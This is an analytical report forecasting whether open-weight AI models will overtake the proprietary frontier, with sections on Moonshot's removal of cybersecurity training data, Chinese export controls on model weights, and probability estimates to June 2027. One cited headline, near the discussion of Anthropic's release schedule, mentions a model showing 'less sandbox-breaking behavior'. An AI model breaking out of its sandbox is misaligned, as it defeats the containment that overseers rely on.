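Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the open-weight version of K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on the company's internal hacking test from 90.5% to 81.0% and doubled the number of problems it failed. According to kv.by, Moonshot thinks that open models should not advance offensive hacking, but it plans to restore some of the ability gradually because defenders can use it too.

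The decision lowered the best open-weight score by less than those figures suggest, because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which is also open-weight, scored 85.7% on the same test. The best open-weight score was therefore 4.8 points lower than it would have been with the original K3.1 Pro, not 9.5. Withholding a skill has a limited effect when another developer releases a similarly capable model, and outsiders can also train the missing skill back into the weights.

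### Government limits on publishing weights

China has introduced a registration rule and proposed stricter controls. Under the proposal of 16 October, companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of some advanced models, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). A model would be covered if it met any one of three conditions:

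- Its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities when the company exports it.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) names Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as models that reach the size limit. K3.1 Pro also reaches it, with 2.8 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and took about 10²⁵ operations to train, so only a top-ten ranking would bring it under the rule.

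The proposal exempts technology that is already in the public domain, for example through an open-source release. But the weights of a new model aren't public until the developer uploads them, so the exemption might not cover the upload. The commerce ministry has also proposed automatic approval for open-source technology, which could solve this problem. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), companies can't rely on that yet because it depends on the final rules.

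The registration rule has applied since 16 October. Companies must register before they export any technology on the proposed list, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) gives licensing model weights for use abroad as an example. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after the rule took effect, so the rule evidently didn't prevent a major release. The consultation on the stricter controls ended on 15 November, and the law firm still described them as a proposal on 3 December. Thorbecke's *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* argues that the Chinese government is not stopping open releases now but is making clear that it can.

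The proposed controls don't apply when foreigners use a model through an app or a paid service. A Chinese developer could therefore sell a model immediately but might have to wait for permission to publish the weights. A 90-day review would have raised K3.1 Pro's lag from 64 days to 142. If the government refused permission, the model would stay proprietary and raise the score that open-weight models have to beat.

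Anthropic has given US lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government block the release of a model that poses an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage (*Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, The Business Times). The Trump administration has so far rejected calls for more oversight. The government would have to use any such power before a model's weights were published, because nobody can recall them afterwards. It was able to have Fable 5 switched off in June because Anthropic ran the model as a service. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

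### If the frontier stood still

A long enough pause by proprietary developers would let open-weight models overtake them without a breakthrough. Suppose the gap is 8 ECI points, no company releases a better proprietary model for N months, and open-weight models keep gaining 14 points a year. The gap after N months is then

8 − 14N/12.

| Length of the freeze | Gap at the end |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 6.8 points |
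| 3 months | 4.5 points |
| 6 months | 1.0 point |
| 7 months | −0.2 points (open-weight models lead) |

If proprietary models stopped improving, the crossover would come after 6.9 months. Epoch's range for the gap, 7 to 11 points, gives 6 to 9.4 months. If proprietary models kept improving at half their usual speed, the crossover would take almost 14 months.

The most doubtful assumption is that followers would keep their pace with no newer leader to copy. A simple model shows how much depends on it. Let a be the share of their progress that followers could make on their own, and assume that the rest shrinks in proportion to the gap, because there is less and less left to copy. The time to a crossover, in months, is then

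6.9 × ln(1/a) / (1 − a).

| Share of progress that doesn't depend on copying | Time to crossover |
|---|---|
| All of it | 6.9 months |
| Half | 9.5 months |
| A quarter | 12.7 months |
| A tenth | 17.5 months |
| None | Never |

If open-weight models made no independent progress, they would still be 2.9 points behind after 6.9 months and would keep getting closer without overtaking. The actual share of their progress that is independent is unknown, but half is a reasonable guess. Ho and colleagues estimate that almost half of progress at the frontier comes from using more computing power, which open-weight developers could also do without a leader to follow, and these developers also invent some methods themselves. If the share is about half, a crossover is more likely after nine or ten months than after seven, though a chip shortage could delay it further.

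The calculation also assumes that all the leading proprietary developers stop releasing better models at the same time, while open-weight developers carry on. Nothing like that happened in 2026. Since February 2024, the typical proprietary record has lasted about seven weeks, less than a quarter of the time needed. The nearest precedent is GPT-4, which held the record for about a year from March 2023. No open-weight model passed it in that time, but open-weight models were much further behind then than they are now.

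How long a lead lasted would depend on whether the proprietary companies kept training models during the freeze. Under the original assumptions, open-weight models would be 2.5 points ahead after nine months. If the companies had kept improving their models in private at 14 points a year, they could restore the 8-point gap by releasing them as soon as the freeze ended. If they had stopped training as well, they would be 2.5 points behind when they resumed, but they could download the model that had passed them and learn from it.

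## Estimating the chance of a future crossover

By early December 2026, no open-weight model had clearly overtaken the proprietary frontier on a broad measure, so forecasters have to estimate the chance of a crossover from indirect evidence. They can count past failures to overtake it, extrapolate the trend in open-weight models' lag, or compare the current gap with the size of recent improvements. Each method can give a badly wrong estimate when used alone.

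### Counting past failures

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen at the next try when it has happened s times in n tries:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

All 17 models that set an overall record on Epoch AI's index between March 2023 and September 2026 were proprietary. With s = 0 and n = 17, the chance that an open-weight model sets the next record is 1/19, or about 5%. The same formula can be applied to just the open-weight models that had a chance to take the lead. Of 324 open models tracked, yaroslavvb lists 23 that set a new open-weight record by June 2026, and Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro have set two more since. None of those 25 passed the best proprietary model, so the chance that the next one does is 1/27, or about 4%.

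A forecast usually covers a period, not a single record. After n failures, the same rule gives the chance of at least one success in the next k tries as

k / (n + k + 1).

If proprietary records continue to be broken about every seven weeks, there will be three or four new records in six months. With n = 17, the chance that an open-weight model sets at least one of them is 14% to 18%.

Those percentages depend heavily on the starting assumption. Laplace's rule initially treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which implies a 50% chance that an open-weight model sets the first record. Few people who knew the companies' budgets would have started at 50%. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%. It gives an open-weight model under a 3% chance of setting the next record and an 8% to 10% chance of setting at least one of the next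 three or four.

The records aren't independent either. OpenAI set 12 of the 17, and several were successive versions of one line of models. The chips, money and staff that produced one record were still available for the next. If the number of independent tries is closer to three, one for each company on the list, Laplace's rule gives 1/5, or 20%. This is a reason to be less sure that proprietary models will stay ahead in the long run. Over a few months, though, the dependence is a reason to be more sure, because whatever kept them ahead in November will probably still be there in February.

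A count also ignores distance. It gives the same 5% whether the best open-weight model is one point behind or twenty.

### Extending the trend in the lag

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, calculated how far the best open-weight model had lagged behind proprietary models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at each point in time. The lag had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and a straight line fitted to it in June 2026 reached zero around 3 December of that year.

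The title was partly a joke. Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks run by Artificial Analysis, and the trend line for the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. Much of the overall improvement had come from coding, where the lag fell from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks, the lag had grown moderately. Dborin concluded that the same method could predict either a crossover by Christmas or a steady five-month lag, depending on the measure, and didn't endorse the December date.

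On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by Raschka's measure. The straight-line prediction was therefore off by about three months, and the flat-average prediction by a little under two months.

The test isn't exact, because Raschka used a different index. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as a statistical estimate of general capability across many tests. It is closer in design to Epoch's index than to the weighted average that Dborin used. That weighted average had also changed by December, with a different set of benchmarks in version 5.0.1. But the change of index doesn't make the December date correct. On version 5 the best open-weight model trailed by 19 points in mid-November, so the lag hadn't reached zero there either.

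Revisions to the index also change the trend. In April, GPT-5.5 led Kimi K2.6 by 6 points (Artificial Analysis, *Recent open weights model launches*, 2026). In June, after the index moved to version 4.1, the same two models were 12 points apart (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

The choice of end point matters just as much. By yaroslavvb's figures, the lag was 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. A line through those two points reaches zero in September 2026. GLM-5.2 came out less than two months after V4 Pro, with a lag of 3.4 months. If it replaces V4 Pro as the end point, the line reaches zero at the end of March 2027.

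A more basic problem with any straight line is that followers always need some time to copy a new method, so the lag could fall from ten months to three and then stop falling. A curve that levels off at two months would fit much of the same history as the line that reaches zero, but it would predict no crossover.

### Comparing the gap with the usual jump

To overtake the best proprietary model, a new open-weight model has to improve on the previous best open-weight score by more than the gap between the two groups. Two recent launches came fairly close on the Artificial Analysis index, each leaving a gap of 3 points. In July the gap was 9 points, and K3 raised the best open-weight score by 6. In October the gap was 12 points, and K3.1 Pro raised the best open-weight score by 9, from 46 to 55.

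The 3-point gap that KV.by reported in October never applied to a downloadable model because, by the time Moonshot published the weights, Artificial Analysis had changed the index and Google had announced a stronger model.

Epoch's index is better suited to this comparison. Its scale is linear, as Epoch AI explains, so ten points should mean the same improvement anywhere on it, and a jump made at one level can be set against a gap at another. The May edition from Epoch AI gives this sequence of best open-weight models:

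| New best open-weight model | Released | ECI | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | – |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 1.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 1.7 |

In the September edition, K3 scored about 5.3 points above GLM-5.2. That is the largest of the six jumps, which have a mean of about 2.5 points, but it is well short of the average gap of 8 points.

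Small jumps are common and large ones rare, so an exponential distribution is a reasonable rough description. It gives the chance that a jump exceeds x points as

e^(−x/m),

where m is the mean jump. With m at 2.5, a new open-weight record has a 4% chance of clearing a gap of 8 points, a 14% chance of clearing 5 and a 30% chance of clearing 3. A crossover is therefore much more likely if a strong open-weight model happens to arrive late in a proprietary release cycle, when the gap is at its narrowest.

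A crossover would require a very large jump, and six jumps are too few to infer much about jumps that size. The scores are also uncertain, since Epoch's 11-point range for K2.6 is wider than any jump on the list. A longer gap between models doesn't reliably bring a larger jump either. DeepSeek-V3.2 came more than four months after the Qwen3 model and gained less than a point, while K2.6 gained 1.7 points after 13 days.

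### How long a lead would last

An open-weight lead would end when a proprietary developer released something better. Since February 2024, the median record on Epoch's index has lasted about seven weeks. If new records arrive at random with that median gap, the chance that a lead lasts at least w weeks is 2^(−w/7).

| Length of lead | Chance of lasting that long |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 65% |
| 91 days | 28% |
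| 6 months | 8% |

If proprietary records came exactly every seven weeks instead, an open-weight model that took the lead at a random moment would keep it for three and a half weeks on average and never for 91 days. The timing of real releases is somewhere between regular and random. The three open-weight models that came closest to the record were Llama 3.1 405B, the Qwen3 model and the original R1. The next proprietary record came 51, 13 and 70 days after them, respectively. If they had taken the lead, they would have kept it for about six weeks on average.

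In autumn 2026 the leading companies were releasing models faster than that, but many of the new models didn't take first place. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra reached second place, and that Google's Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November, made only a small gain over Gemini 4 Carbon.

Anthropic's release schedule matters most for the coming months because Claude Fable 5.2 held first place at the beginning of December. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covered the release of Fable 5.2 on 10 November, 70 days after Fable 5.1. If Anthropic keeps to intervals of 70 to 84 days, the next version will arrive between mid-January and early February 2027.

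### How earlier forecasts turned out

Predictions that open-weight models would overtake proprietary ones have a poor record. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote in an open letter that he expected Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry, starting the following year. Llama 4 Maverick, part of the next generation, came out in April 2025 and scored 11.6 ECI points below the record. Meta later put its strongest models behind a paid service. Zuckerberg set no end date, but the prediction failed for 2025, and Meta has since stopped pursuing that goal in the form he described.

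Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was blunter in October 2023: "Open source AI models will soon become unbeatable. Period." On the play-money betting site Manifold, about 400 people traded on whether he would prove right by the end of 2025. The market, *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?*, resolved NO.

That market required much more than a crossover. It would resolve YES only if the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky judged it decisively clear that open models were more powerful or more cost-efficient. He would have looked for leaderboards full of open models with the closed ones far behind, or for most business spending going to open models. A two-point lead on every index would not have been enough. Late in 2025 one trader objected to a price of 1%, because Kimi K2 Thinking seemed to match the best closed models at about a quarter of the cost. Another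 had complained earlier that the question would resolve NO even if the spirit of it came true.

Forecasts about catching up have a better record. In the Metaculus question *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4*, 63 people predicted whether an open model would reach GPT-4's ability before 2027. The question resolved Yes, with the community forecast at 99%. The forecasters deserve only modest credit, because the final figure doesn't show how early they became confident. Llama 3.1 405B had already scored higher than the original GPT-4 on Epoch's index by July 2024.

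Some forecasters underestimated how quickly open-weight models would catch up. In 2024 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini posed a question that assumed open models trailed equivalent closed ones by about two years. He thought this delay had been fairly steady since GPT-2 and gave GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B as the latest example, but those two models came out only 16 months apart. The delays measured in 2026 were two to ten months. In July 2026, analysts did not expect a Chinese model as strong as Claude Fable 5 until early 2027. On Raschka's index, K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 by 4 November, when K3.1 Pro's weights were released.

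Metaculus' 18 forecasters together also gave a 20% chance to *Frontier Open-Source AI?*, a question that resolved Yes. The Brier score, the usual measure of a forecast's accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. This forecast scores 0.64, whereas always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. But no open-weight model had clearly set an overall record, so the question presumably required something easier than overtaking the best proprietary models.

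Predicting that open-weight models would remain a short time behind the best proprietary models would have been more accurate than predicting either a takeover or long delays. This is useful for the next forecast because it shows that past forecasts were wrong in both directions.

### What forecasters say about the next few years

The most precise current forecast comes from FutureSearch, a forecasting service. Its *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026) gives a 13% chance that an open-weight model will hold first place on "a major aggregate AI benchmark leaderboard" for at least 25% of the days in 2027.

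A quarter of the year is 91 days, which need not be consecutive, and a tied day counts as half. FutureSearch gives a 35% to 45% chance that an open-weight model reaches first place. Dividing the 13% chance of reaching 91 days by those figures implies that, once an open-weight model takes first place, such models have a 29% to 37% chance of reaching the full 91 days. If the median lead lasts seven weeks, a single lead has a 28% chance of lasting that long. The two estimates agree well, since several shorter leads could also add up to 91 days.

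FutureSearch's forecast of 35% to 45% is harder to justify. Even with a generous starting assumption, Laplace's rule gives 28% over a year with seven new records. FutureSearch's question accepts any major leaderboard, which gives an open-weight model more chances than a single index would. But it made the forecast in mid-2026, when the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, trailed by about 9 points. By mid-November, the gap on the new version of the same index was 19 points.

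Carlini's question is still open for later years. Manifold's *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release to it being reproduced* is a prediction market on the length of that delay in 2027. The delay is the number of months between the release of the best downloadable model and that of the first closed model to match it, judged by average score over diverse benchmarks. The market's expected value is 9.3 months.

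| Delay in 2027 | Chance implied by the market |
|---|---|
| Zero or less | 18% |
| Up to 2 months | 10% |
| 2 to 6 months | 22% |
| 6 to 12 months | 24% |
| More than 12 months | 26% |

The top row amounts to a crossover. But only two people had traded, so the prices are little more than their opinions. The price in the bottom row looks too high, because every open-weight record on yaroslavvb's list was less than ten months behind at release, and nothing since suggests the lag is about to pass a year.

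Another market's probability is hard to use because its question is vague. Manifold's *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI?* stood at 75%, with 16 traders and a closing date in 2030. It takes its premise from the blog Astral Codex Ten. One trader argued that the premise was already false because, by their estimate, the gap had not exceeded eight months since mid-2023. Another took "one year" to mean loosely that open models wouldn't trade places with the leaders every few months, and suggested asking directly whether the best open model would surpass the best closed one. If traders disagree about what the question means, the 75% doesn't measure a single belief, and it doesn't imply a 25% chance of a crossover.

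### A worked forecast to June 2027

Here is a claim that evidence could settle:

> On at least one day from 7 December 2026 to 6 June 2027, a model whose weights anyone can download scores at least one point higher on the ECI than every proprietary model then available to the general public. Scores are taken from the edition of the index in force on 1 July 2027.

Using a later edition gives Epoch time to test new models, and fixing the date stops people from choosing the edition that suits them. The one-point margin rules out near-ties, but it is smaller than the uncertainty in most scores.

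The Artificial Analysis index would be a riskier choice. It went from version 4.0 in April 2026 to 5.0.1 in November, so the version named in a bet might not exist when the bet ends. A crossover would also be less likely on this index. Most of K3.1 Pro's gain over K3 came from two tests of command-line work, and further gains on those tests alone couldn't close its 19-point gap to Fable 5.2. Under the weights in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, perfect scores on both would now add only about 13 points, and a perfect score on HLE-Diamond as well would bring the total to about 19. An open-weight model would realistically have to improve on most of the nine tests at once.

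For the ECI claim, let G be the gap on the day of an open-weight release, m the mean jump and n the number of new open-weight records in six months. The chance of at least one crossover is

1 − (1 − e^(−(G + 1)/m))ⁿ,

where the extra 1 is the required margin. The inputs come from the figures above. The average gap is 8 points and the mean jump 2.5. In the 327 days after R1-0528 there were five new open-weight records, one every 65 days, so six months should bring about three. With those values, each release has a 2.7% chance and the six months together have 8%.

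| Change to the inputs | Chance per release | Chance in six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 8% |
| Gap of 5 points | 9.1% | 25% |
| Gap of 11 points | 0.8% | 2% |
| Mean jump of 4 points | 10.5% | 28% |
| Mean jump of 1.9 points (K3 left out) | 0.9% | 3% |
| Five releases | 2.7% | 13% |
| One release | 2.7% | 3% |
| No one-point margin | 4.1% | 12% |

The estimate depends far more on the gap and the mean jump than on the number of releases. Leaving out a single model, K3, cuts the 8% estimate by more than half, so it may be off by more than a few points.

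Real events could produce the conditions in these rows. If the leading proprietary developers released no better models for three months, the gap would narrow to about 4.5 points and the chance of a crossover would be close to that in the second row. If a company with as much computing power as the leaders published its best weights, the mean jump could rise to 4 points or more. China's proposed licence for exporting the largest models could reduce the number of releases to one, or to none from the strongest Chinese developers.

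The count of past records gives a chance of 8% to 18% for the same six months. FutureSearch's figure for first place on any major leaderboard, taken as 40% for the year, is about 23% for six months if the chance is spread evenly. That figure is for an easier claim, since a lead of any size on any one of several leaderboards would count. The trend in the lag doesn't give a usable estimate, because the same data support either a crossover date or no crossover at all.

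A reasonable estimate is that the claim has about a 10% chance of proving true, though anything from 4% to 20% is defensible. This is slightly above the calculated figure, because a sample of six jumps probably understates how large an unusual jump could be. It is not higher, because the latest figures suggest a gap at least as wide as the 8 points assumed. Fable 5.2 came out after K3.1 Pro's weights, and Anthropic will probably release another version in the first half of the period.

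Requiring a longer lead lowers the estimate. If the median lead lasts seven weeks, 65% of leads would last at least 30 days and 28% at least 91 days. The chance of a crossover then falls to about 6% if the lead must last a month and about 3% if it must last three months.

An open-weight model is far more likely to catch up with Fable 5.2 by 6 June than to overtake the best proprietary model, which is unlikely. Fable 5.2 will have been out for almost seven months by then. On Raschka's index, K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 after 64 days and passed Fable 5 after at most 148. But on the ECI, open-weight models take six months on average to match a proprietary model's score, and GPT-5's went unmatched for more than eight. A chance of around 75% that some open-weight model matches Fable 5.2 by 6 June seems fair.

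The estimate should change as models come out. Suppose a new Fable arrives on 1 February and widens the gap to 12 points, with about two open-weight releases still to come. The chance of a crossover in the remaining months falls to about 1%. Suppose instead that by 7 March no proprietary model has set a new record and open-weight models have narrowed the gap to 4.5 points. With one or two releases left, the chance is about 16%, twice the original estimate even though half the time has passed.
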